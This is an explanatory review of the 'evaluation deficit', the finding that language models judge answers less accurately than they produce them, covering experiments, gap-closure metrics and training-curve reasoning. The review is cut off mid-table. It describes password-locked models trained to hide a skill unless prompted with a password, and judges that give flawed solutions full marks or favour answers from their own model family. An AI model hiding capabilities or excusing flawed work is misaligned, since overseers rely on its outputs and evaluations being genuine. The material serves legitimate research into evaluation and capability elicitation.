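# Whether small amounts of judgment training close language models' evaluation deficits

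## The evaluation deficit and the explanation that judging is unfamiliar

Large language models are programs that produce text, but developers and researchers increasingly also use them to judge answers, often ones written by another model. They use these judgments to compare models, filter data and pick the best of several attempts at a problem. Models often judge answers less accurately than their ability to produce answers would suggest, and this shortfall is the *evaluation deficit*. People usually find checking a solution easier than finding one, so it would be natural to expect a model that solves a problem to do at least as well at checking somebody else's attempt.

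Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked GPT 6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to grade a solution to a school problem. In the problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The solution gave the right answer, 20, without deriving it. It cited a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and said the answer was 20 because 20 is the number that fits. While grading, the model worked the problem correctly: with *t* trucks, *t* + 2*t* = 60, so *t* = 20. It then credited the student with that equation, treated the invented principle as unnecessary but harmless, and gave 3 points out of 3, the grade for a solution with no flaw in its reasoning.

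One explanation for the evaluation deficit is that judging is unfamiliar to a model that learned to continue text. If so, a little training in judging should remove most of the deficit. A deficit that remains after such training has a more fundamental cause than unfamiliarity.

### Training, and the jobs of judge, verifier and critic

A model's training runs in stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes a vast amount of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each position assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token a little more probable. Researchers call this objective autoregressive. It doesn't specifically require the model to judge anything, although the text surely includes marked homework, book reviews and arguments about who was right.

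*Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. For mathematics, the reward commonly depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a model can earn it without ever having to identify where someone else's argument goes wrong.

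A *judge* is a model that gives verdicts, usually on quality or preference, such as a score out of ten or a choice between two replies. A *verifier* decides whether a solution is correct. A *critic* is trained to say whether an answer is wrong and what is wrong with it. Any general-purpose model can be prompted to act as a judge or verifier, and most of the early evidence comes from models used this way, without special training.

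### The founding experiments

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarisation, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. For each task, the model wrote a response, which paid workers marked as correct or incorrect, and separately picked the correct response from a list. At least one model beat people at writing responses but trailed them at picking the correct one on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on 7.

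Scores for writing and scores for selecting sit on different scales, so a raw difference between them means little. West and colleagues therefore used people as the yardstick. If *g* is performance at generating, *u* is performance at understanding and *t* is a task, their hypothesis reads

$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \implies u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

In other words, a person who writes as well as the model will understand such writing better than the model does, by some sizeable margin $\epsilon$. The deficit is relative to what we would expect from a human with the same writing ability, so a model could have it and still be quite a good judge.

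The gap widened when the wrong options were subtle. On XSUM, a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were far off the topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in small ways. People stayed accurate in both conditions. The researchers also questioned models about their own output. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then said the story mentions only one design. West and colleagues suggested that the training objective may be the cause, because it rewards reproducing text directly and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. They did not test this hypothesis.

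*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2024) compares how well models solve and grade the same questions. Four models answered 905 trivia questions, and three of them then graded the answers as correct or incorrect without a reference answer. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly and graded other models' answers with 80% accuracy. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 79% and 62%. PaLM-2, a Google model, was better at grading (70%) than at answering (66%).

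Most of the shortfall in that experiment came from grading Vicuna-13b, a weak open model whose rambling output often posed new questions alongside an answer. GPT-4's grading accuracy fell to 64% on that output, against 87% and 88% on the tidier answers of PaLM-2 and GPT-3.5. So part of what looks like poor judgment is confusion over what counts as an answer. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of the errors either. On questions that GPT-4 had itself answered correctly, it rejected 356 correct answers and accepted 118 wrong ones, out of 2,236 verdicts. It also accepted 35 of 45 correct answers to questions it had got wrong, which fits the finding of *The Future of Facts* (2026) that models can verify some facts before they can produce them.

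A stricter design removes the other models altogether. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled several answers from a model, scored one drawn at random, and then showed the model its own answers and scored the one it chose. The quantity of interest is

$$\text{DG-DIFF} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}$$

where $S_{\text{disc}}$ is the average score of the chosen answers and $S_{\text{gen}}$ that of the random ones. Any skill at judging should make this positive wherever the sampled answers differ in quality. The tests covered school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following. In 54 of 56 of them the model's choice was not reliably better than the random draw, and sometimes it was clearly worse. LLaMA-2 70B Chat, an open model from Meta, scored 42.5% on the mathematics problems with a random answer and 36.6% with the answer it preferred. GPT-4-turbo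 went from 93.6% to 94.3%, though a model that is right so often leaves itself very little to choose between.

Two experiments by Jiang and colleagues bear on the unfamiliarity explanation. In the first, they doubled and tripled the number of worked examples of choosing in the prompt, a weak form of practice, and the difference stayed small or negative. In the second, they replaced the wrong candidates with obviously wrong ones, and choosing improved, by a large margin on trivia. The models could evidently follow the instruction to choose but had difficulty telling close candidates apart, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the task's format is the whole problem.

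Jiang and colleagues' most suggestive result concerns two models that were pretrained differently from the others. Flan-T5-XXL learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and Flan-UL2 learned from a mixture of such tasks, while the other models learned to predict the next token. The deficit did not appear in these two models on the tested datasets, with one trivial exception. On trivia, choosing an answer beat drawing one at random by 5.8 percentage points for Flan-T5-XXL and 4.2 for Flan-UL2; on truthfulness, the advantages were 6.0 and 4.8. On mathematics both gained about a point, and on instruction following the differences were close to zero, slightly negative for Flan-T5-XXL. Jiang and colleagues warned against concluding that the autoregressive objective, next-token prediction, causes the deficit, because the models also differ in their training data and in how much of each input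 they see during pretraining. Results from two models cannot separate these causes. Both models also scored far lower than the best autoregressive models on most of the tasks, which left more room for choosing to improve on random drawing.

### Three explanations

The *format explanation* holds that a model already has what it needs to judge but has had little practice turning that into verdicts. Some researchers call it the out-of-distribution explanation, because requests for verdicts are unlike most of the text the model trained on. The explanation predicts errors like those GPT-4 made when judging answers to trivia questions it had already answered correctly.

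The *knowledge explanation* is that the model judges badly because it does not know the facts or methods that decide the case. A grader who has never seen a theorem cannot tell whether a proof misuses it, even after a lot of grading practice. The *capacity explanation* is that the model cannot carry out the steps needed for a correct verdict, given its size and the amount of reasoning it may write out. Checking a long proof may require keeping track of a dozen earlier claims at once, and a model that must reply with a single word cannot write them down.

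All of these explanations could be true together, in different proportions for different tasks. Brief training can help distinguish them. A few hundred labelled verdicts can show a model what a verdict looks like, how strict to be, and which of its existing skills to use, but they are unlikely to teach it a branch of mathematics and don't increase its size. A deficit that mostly disappears after such training would therefore suggest a problem with format, while one that remains would suggest a lack of knowledge or capacity, though brief training might also change other things that complicate this inference.

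Sun and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on final answers has given models a habit of solving the problem, seeing that the answers match, and then excusing whatever reasoning led there. This explanation fits none of the three neatly, since the habit would come from too much practice at a related task. Judgment training might still help, but it would have to break this habit as well as teach models to judge. Sun and colleagues did not vary the training of any model, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

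### The deficit in 2026

Their measurements are the clearest evidence that current models still have the deficit. They built 1,001 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems in which the final answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. They introduced the flaws by removing a premise from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or having a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. In the grading task, a model caught a flawed solution if it gave it less than full marks. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of them, GPT 5 caught 51.6%, and the best performer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions.

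For comparison, 195 American adults solved 80.8% of an easier subset of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions. Their grading score was about 6 points lower than their solving score, while the gap was more than 11 points for Claude Fable 5 and about 70 for o1. The human test used only grade-school problems, and the models did worse on harder ones, so the comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage.

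Some of the models' errors also reflect differences over standards. Graders mostly caught circular reasoning, struggled with shuffled steps and did poorly when a step was missing, though people were close to chance on missing steps too. A teacher might well forgive a correct calculation written in an odd order, and GPT-5.4 did so, writing that the order was not ideal but contained no real logical flaw. The prompt did include an example showing that shuffled work should lose marks. But being lenient about presentation is a different problem from being unable to see an error, and a few examples of the wanted strictness might quickly correct the leniency.

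Specialised training has not always removed the deficit. Sun and colleagues tested process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers. The researchers suspect that the training labels are the cause. Developers often label a step by having a strong model continue from it repeatedly and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a bad step, so the step may be labelled as good.

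On multiple-choice questions, the deficit is smaller and harder to measure. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 87.3% of the questions correctly and judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy. But GPT-5.5 was right 80.5% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

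A stricter comparison is the *solve-and-compare baseline*, the accuracy a model would reach by solving each question itself and accepting only answers that match its own. Because each question has a single right option, this method gives the correct verdict whenever the model solves the question correctly, so Claude Sonnet 5 should have judged at least 87.3% of answers correctly. It fell only slightly short, and the 87.3% covers only the 7,561 of 8,000 questions for which it gave usable answers. Counting the rest as failures would lower the baseline to 82.5%, below its accuracy as a judge.

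The rate at which models accept wrong answers is the more informative figure. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that includes images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and its overall accuracy was 70%. Choi and colleagues asked for short outputs without long written reasoning, and the models might have done better with more room to reason.

How much a model's two roles disagree also depends on the kind of question. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 when it judged its own examples of a concept, but 0.31 when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answer it. These scores limit how far self-checking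 can be trusted, but they don't show which step failed, because a model may rewrite the question wrongly and then answer it correctly.

The evidence is most mixed for written proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an account of the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that its automated grading gave the same score as human graders for almost all solutions, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made significant errors as graders and scored some models too generously. Agreement is lower outside competition mathematics. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), on research-level mathematics, AI graders agreed with human evaluation of code used in proofs 54.2% of the time, and a purpose-built checking procedure raised this to 63.3%.

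A smaller model's accuracy at judging one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy at judging another. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B reached 95.9% accuracy at judging mathematics answers but 58.7% on general reasoning, with verdicts limited to ten tokens. On tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal, *Blind Spots* (2026) found that repeated attempts helped small models get closer to a much larger one at solving the tasks, but they remained well behind it at recognising which attempt had worked.

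In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that larger models and models that solve problems more accurately also tend to judge more accurately. This is weak evidence that knowledge and capacity set the limit, because larger models are also better at following unfamiliar instructions. However, stronger solvers were more likely to approve wrong answers when the answers were their own or came from a model of the same family.

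The best current evidence for the format explanation comes from a study that involved no training. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models judge olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a judge accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automated search then produced twelve prompts, each directing the judge to a different kind of check. The open model GPT-OSS-120B found the annotated error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, counting an error as found if the model caught it with any one of the prompts. The prompts were too harsh to use alone, and the worst of them led to the rejection of 37% of correct proofs.

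A second search found a balanced set, also of twelve calls, whose combined vote raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three proof collections. Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have much of the mathematical ability needed to grade proofs, but that ordinary grading prompts fail to draw it out. However, twelve calls also give a model twelve times as many chances to reason about each proof, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

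## What a training curve can and cannot show

A training experiment can keep the prompt and the computation per verdict fixed, unlike Naik and colleagues' search for better prompts. Researchers measure how accurately a model judges, train it on *n* labelled examples of judging, and measure again on questions it has not seen. Repeating this for several values of *n* gives a learning curve. How strongly a fast-rising curve supports the format explanation depends on how much the model's accuracy could have risen and on what the examples could have taught it.

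### Gap closure and the choice of ceiling

*Gap closure* is the share of the distance between untrained accuracy and a stated ceiling that training removes:

$$C(n) = \frac{A_n - A_0}{A^* - A_0}$$

Here $A_n$ is judging accuracy after *n* examples, $A_0$ is accuracy before training, and $A^*$ is the ceiling. A value of 0 means training did not change accuracy, and a value of 1 means the judge reached the ceiling.

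The measure closely resembles "performance gap recovered", which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had weaker models supervise stronger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Performance gap recovered is the strong model's gain over its weak supervisor, divided by the gain it would have made if trained on true labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses this measure.

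Suppose training raises a judge's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.78. If the ceiling is perfect accuracy, training has closed 42% of the gap. If the ceiling is 0.90, perhaps because the same model reached that score with much more data, the figure is 57%. If the ceiling is 0.82, it is 80%. The training run is the same in each case, so the percentage of the gap closed means very little unless the ceiling is also reported.

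Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, rescaled accuracy in this way for 30 tasks, most of them classification and question answering. Their ceiling was the higher of human accuracy and the best accuracy they saw with up to 5,000 examples. This suits their purpose of predicting how many examples a task needs. But when the best observed accuracy sets the ceiling, some run must close the whole gap, so we learn only where the curve levelled off.

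Perfect accuracy is a poor ceiling for preference verdicts, because people disagree about which of two replies is better. In *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of how few examples it takes to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, human annotators agreed with one another 78% to 82% of the time on 50 pairs of replies, with partial credit for ties. A judge that improved from 65% to 75% accuracy on such data would close 29% of the gap to perfect accuracy, but over 60% of the gap to an agreement rate of 81%. A judge can exceed even that rate, because one that predicts the majority view can agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other.

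The formula fails when the starting point is above the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports such a case on a test of moral judgment, where the weak supervisor scored 89.4% and the strong model trained on true labels scored 86.5%. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the same two models scored 11.6% and 12.6%, so the difference between no recovery and full recovery was one percentage point.

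The choice of test questions matters as much as the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies by how much people would like them. On the domain used for training, the best model trained on weak labels scored slightly higher than a ceiling model trained on true labels. On new domains, it scored 5.45 points lower than a model trained on true labels from those domains. The weak labels accounted for only 0.23 points of that gap. The rest came from the change of domain and would also have affected a model trained on true labels from the original domain.

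### The solve-and-compare baseline

The solve-and-compare baseline is the natural ceiling for the evaluation deficit because it converts a model's skill at producing answers into the judging accuracy that skill should give. The baseline is easy to derive on a balanced test set, where half of the candidate answers are right. Let *p* be the chance that the model solves a problem.

If the candidate is right, it matches the model's own answer with probability *p*, and the model then accepts it. If the candidate is wrong, the verdict is incorrect only when the model makes the very same mistake. Let *c* be the chance that a wrong answer of the model's own matches the wrong candidate. The verdict is then correct with probability $1 - (1-p)c$. Averaging the two halves gives

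$$A_{\text{solve}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p + 1 - (1-p)\,c\,\right]$$

With *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.2, the ceiling is (0.70 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.82. The judge that rose from 0.62 to 0.78 has therefore closed 80% of the gap between its starting score and the ceiling.

The value of *c* depends on the kind of answer. If the answers are large numbers and models seldom make the same mistake, *c* is near 0 and the baseline is 0.85. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so *c* is 1 and the baseline falls to *p*, or 0.70. The judge's score of 0.78 would then exceed this supposed ceiling.

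The derivation also assumes that *p* is the same for right and wrong candidates, which often fails. Wrong candidates tend to come from problems that were hard for the models that wrote them, and those problems are probably hard for the judge too. If the judge solves 85% of the problems that have right candidates and 55% of those that have wrong ones, its average is still 70%, but the baseline rises to 0.88 and the gap closure drops from 80% to 62%. The baseline falls back to 0.81 if models also share more of their mistakes on hard problems, so that *c* is 0.5 for the wrong candidates. Lu and colleagues' finding that strong solvers approve wrong answers from their own model family suggests that shared mistakes are common within a family.

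Experimenters can avoid these assumptions by having the judge solve every problem in the test set and scoring the comparisons directly. They can also give each problem one right and one wrong candidate, which makes *p* equal by construction.

Even a carefully measured baseline isn't an upper bound. A judge may spot an arithmetic slip in a solution to a problem it couldn't have solved, and so do better than it would by solving the problem and comparing answers. The baseline also doesn't suit every task. Sun and colleagues' flawed solutions all ended in the right answer, so a judge that only compared answers would accept them whenever it solved the problem. For those solutions, and for proofs, the ceiling has to be based on something else, such as the accuracy of human graders.

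### What each explanation predicts

A model that doesn't know a fact will usually fail both to answer a question about it and to judge someone else's answer. The solve-and-compare baseline already accounts for this ignorance. Missing knowledge can explain a deficit against that baseline only if judging requires it and solving doesn't. For example, the model may need to know whether a theorem the candidate cites is true, even though it would have solved the problem by a different method. If the deficit is measured against perfect accuracy instead, either kind of ignorance can explain it.

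| | Format explanation | Knowledge explanation | Capacity explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rise | Steep over the first tens or hundreds of examples | Slow, as examples cover more facts and methods | Slight, and soon over |
| Plateau | Near the solve-and-compare baseline | Below it, with errors where the model lacks a fact or method | Below it, with errors where checking takes the most steps |
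| Transfer | To new subjects with the same kind of verdict | Mostly within the subjects trained on | To new subjects, but not to longer or harder checks |
| Supplying the correct answer | Little gain once the judge has had practice | Large gain where the answer was the missing fact | Gain where comparing answers is enough, little where the reasoning needs checking |
| A larger model | Same plateau relative to its own baseline, with fewer examples | Higher plateau, with rare facts improving last | Higher plateau, as with more room for written reasoning |

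Fast learning can suggest that a model already had a skill, because recovering a skill should be faster than acquiring a new one. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) tested this on small story-writing models. The researchers trained the models until they could no longer write stories containing a twist, then trained them on such stories again. The models regained the ability with far fewer examples than a control model needed to learn it.

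A judge that needs several hundred labels to improve may still have had the skill before training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The model certainly still had the hidden skill, and they tried to recover it without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because one letter gives the model much less information than a whole program. A judge's bare verdict is more like the letter. A judge may need even more labels, because the models in the study had practised the hidden skill recently. In a toy version, models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times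 as much data to unlock.

When a model has to learn many separate things, the curve may start flat. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, compare this to collecting a full set of coupons. If a task involves 100 unrelated concepts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover them all. When Je and Raffel trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, some tasks improved sharply with only 50 examples, while others barely improved at first and then rose. Accuracy before training did not reliably predict which tasks would improve quickly.

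### How much a label can teach

A stronger argument than speed comes from counting information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, so 1,000 yes/no labels carry at most 1,000 bits. Now suppose the test consists of 5,000 unseen questions about unrelated facts, and the untrained judge can only guess. Getting every verdict right would take 5,000 bits. Even 80% accuracy would take about 1,400, because each verdict then needs at least

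$$1 - H(0.2) \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

where $H(0.2) \approx 0.72$ is the uncertainty that remains about a verdict with a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If 1,000 labels produced such a rise, they can't have supplied all the knowledge behind it. In practice, labels about other questions would supply almost none.

For scale, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or weight. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store about 14 billion bits.

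The limit applies only to the labels, not to the text they're attached to. The statement "The Treaty of Tordesillas was signed in 1494", marked as correct, can teach a model the date. A solution marked as correct can teach a method, which takes few bits to describe but may help with thousands of questions. So the argument is strong against the idea that a small set of labels taught the judge many new facts, but weaker against the idea that it taught a few general techniques.

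A few labels can still have a large effect if the model already holds the right rule among several candidates. Ten well-chosen yes/no labels are enough to pick one rule out of 1,024. Donoway and colleagues argue that a single label can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule if only one candidate predicts that label. This can happen, but a learner that treated all the rules as equally likely would have given that label a very low probability. On average, a yes/no label cannot remove more than one bit.

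Written critiques can carry far more information than labels. If a stronger model writes 1,000 critiques of 200 tokens each, and each token carries about one bit that the judge could not have predicted, the set holds about 200,000 bits, 200 times as much as the labels. That is enough to convey many facts and methods, so improvement after such training is poor evidence that the judge only needed practice.

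*LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, draws the same contrast. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. According to the report, text to imitate provides information with every token, whereas reinforcement learning provides roughly one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of reinforcement learning puzzling because a single reward may follow hundreds of thousands of tokens.

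Over a long training run, rewards can do more than bring out behaviour the model already has. Thinking Machines count 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, so the rewards could have provided up to 5.3 million bits of information. When a model makes many attempts at each of 1,000 labelled examples, the rewards add no information about which candidates are correct beyond the labels themselves. But they do identify which of the model's own lines of reasoning led to the right verdict, and the model might learn a better way of checking from that.

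Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much a model has actually learned from its labels. Their *excess description length* is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's surprise at the *i*-th label just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average surprise at labels on new examples. Random labels give a value near zero, since nothing in them carries over. If the skill was already there, the amount learned per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows. If the model has to learn the skill, the amount should rise at first. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, found that a few bits in one example can unlock much of an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes orders of magnitude more information.

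### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The format explanation is a special case of an older claim, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. Zhou and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human raters found its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and preferred them to those of Alpaca, a version of the same model trained on 52,000 examples.

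However, preference ratings may reflect style more than ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the second solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the first copy's response on 84.4% of the problems.

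The study also separated formatting errors from reasoning errors. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. Overall accuracy grew as a power of the number of examples, and larger models gained more from extra data. GPT-4o sorted the errors and, as a fallible judge, may have misclassified some. Still, the results suggest that a single training curve can combine a fast early improvement in formatting with a slower improvement in ability.

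Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute comes from a vague definition. They ask how much information one must add to a model to reach a given score, and define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program *P* that scores at least $\delta$ on task *T* given access to the model's weights $\theta$. The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of trained weights, so these ways of adapting a model can all be compared in bits.

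Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3-32B, an open model, to 72.2%. About 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Most of the performance required only a short program, while the remainder required a far longer one, which reconciles LIMA with its critics. A judge could easily show the same pattern, closing 80% of its gap with 200 examples and only a little more with 20,000. In that case, the format explanation might hold only for the early gain.

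These program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can compute the true minimum, and they leave out the data and computation spent searching for the program. They also depend heavily on the starting model. After pretraining alone, SmolLM3, a small open model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After its developers trained it further, on data that included GSM8K, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to the score. If a judge's developers have already trained it on verdicts, an experimenter's curve likewise shows only the gains that remained after that training.

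### Four meanings of "small"

Researchers call a training run small when it uses few labels, few tokens of supervision, few gradient steps (adjustments to the weights) or little computation. A run can be small by one measure and large by another. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues trained a large model on them for 15 passes in batches of 32, which comes to roughly 470 gradient steps and 11 million tokens processed. A judge trained on 1,000 one-word verdicts gets around 1,000 tokens of supervision. If it learns from the same labels by reinforcement, making 32 attempts at each example and writing 2,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 64 million tokens in a single pass.

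The information argument concerns labels and tokens of supervision. Gradient steps and computation also matter, because a model that practises for a long time can discover a method that no label described. A rise after a few hundred labels is therefore better evidence for the format explanation if training took a few hundred steps than if it took a week of reinforcement learning.

The number of trained parameters can also be a misleading measure of how much training a model needed. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, a change that fits in 26 bytes. The model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% when all the parameters were trained. Such a small change can hardly contain new mathematics,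 which suggests that the ability was already in the model. But finding the change took three passes through 8,523 problems with eight attempts at each, or more than 200,000 attempts. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

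Learning curves often vary the number of distinct examples and the amount of training at once. Raghavendra and colleagues made three passes through the data at every dataset size, so the model trained on 7,500 examples also processed 75 times as many examples as the one trained on 100. Some of its advantage may come from longer training rather than from the additional distinct examples. An experimenter can check this by training for more passes on the small datasets.

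### Fast rises and failed runs

A judge may also improve quickly by finding a shortcut. Suppose 80% of the wrong candidates in a balanced test set are long and 80% of the right ones are short. A judge that rejects every long candidate and accepts every short one will score 0.80 without following the mathematics. In the earlier example, that would count as closing 90% of the gap. Excess description length doesn't rule this out, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures how much the predictions improved, not how the model makes them. Swapping the answers and checking whether the verdicts change accordingly can expose some shortcuts, and so can testing the judge on candidates written by a different model.

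Sometimes training changes only how strict the judge is. A lenient judge that accepts 94% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones has an accuracy of 0.62. If its underlying scores already rank most right answers above most wrong ones, moving the pass mark could raise its accuracy considerably. *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, doesn't depend on the pass mark. If accuracy rises while AUROC stays the same, the judge has learned a better pass mark but has not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is still a real improvement, and the format explanation predicts it.

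A failed training run does not show that a model lacks a skill, because the training method may have been at fault. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to explain mistakes in code well only when given a password, then tried to recover the skill without the password by training on reference critiques. Performance stayed well below the level reached with the password, no matter how many critiques they used. It came very close to that level when they trained on critiques sampled from the strong model that the password-locked model had learned to imitate. In the mathematics task, the model also had the skill, but reinforcement learning did badly because the model without the password imitated such a weak one that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

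Poorly chosen training settings can also flatten a curve. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was about ten times higher for LoRA than for training all the weights. LoRA also learned less well when applied only to the model's attention layers, even with the same number of trained parameters, and in some settings large batches hurt it more than they hurt full training. Someone who reused the settings from full training could easily get a flat curve and blame the model. To check for this, experimenters can first train a model to judge well only when given a password, then see whether the same recipe restores the skill without the password. If it does and the ordinary judge still doesn't improve, a lack of knowledge or capacity becomes a much more plausible explanation.

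## Improvements that use no new correctness labels

If a model judges better after a change that gave it no new information about which answers are correct, it already had what it needed to judge that well. Such changes include rewording the prompt, averaging repeated scores and fine-tuning the model on its own output. They matter for learning curves because researchers usually measure accuracy before training ($A_0$ in the gap closure formula) with a single ordinary prompt. If labelled training adds 12 points but using a better prompt and averaging a few scores would have added 11, the judge learned very little from the labels.

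### Training a model to agree with itself

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to introduce a measure of such conflicts. They asked a model for an answer (the generator query) and asked the same model to judge that answer (the validator query). *Generator-validator consistency* is the share of cases in which the answer and the verdict agree.

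A model that approved everything would agree with itself perfectly, so Li and colleagues added a random element. In some tasks, they randomly asked the model for either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer, and counted the case as consistent if the model's verdict matched the request. In others, the model had to pick out its own answer from two options in random order. Guessing would score 50% on both kinds of task. GPT-4 scored 75.8% on five tasks, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, scored 59.9% on six.

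To raise this score, Li and colleagues had Alpaca-30B answer both queries for a set of unlabelled questions, discarded every pair in which the answer and the verdict conflicted, and fine-tuned the model on the rest using LoRA. They then generated new pairs with the improved model and used them to fine-tune the original model. They ran three rounds, with three passes through the data for arithmetic and six for the other tasks. They don't report how many pairs survived the filter, so the result can't be placed on a learning curve. Each pass took about two hours on eight processors, which is not a tiny amount of training. The arithmetic prompts also included a few worked examples with verdicts, so the method wasn't entirely free of labels.

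The filter can help because two imperfect sources that agree are more likely to be right. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict 75% of the time, with independent errors. Among the answers it approves, the share that are correct is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.75}{0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25} = 0.875$$

If the model makes the same mistake in both roles, the filter keeps the mistake.

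| Task | Agreement before, after one round, after three (%) | Judging accuracy before, after one round, after three (%) |
|---|---|---|
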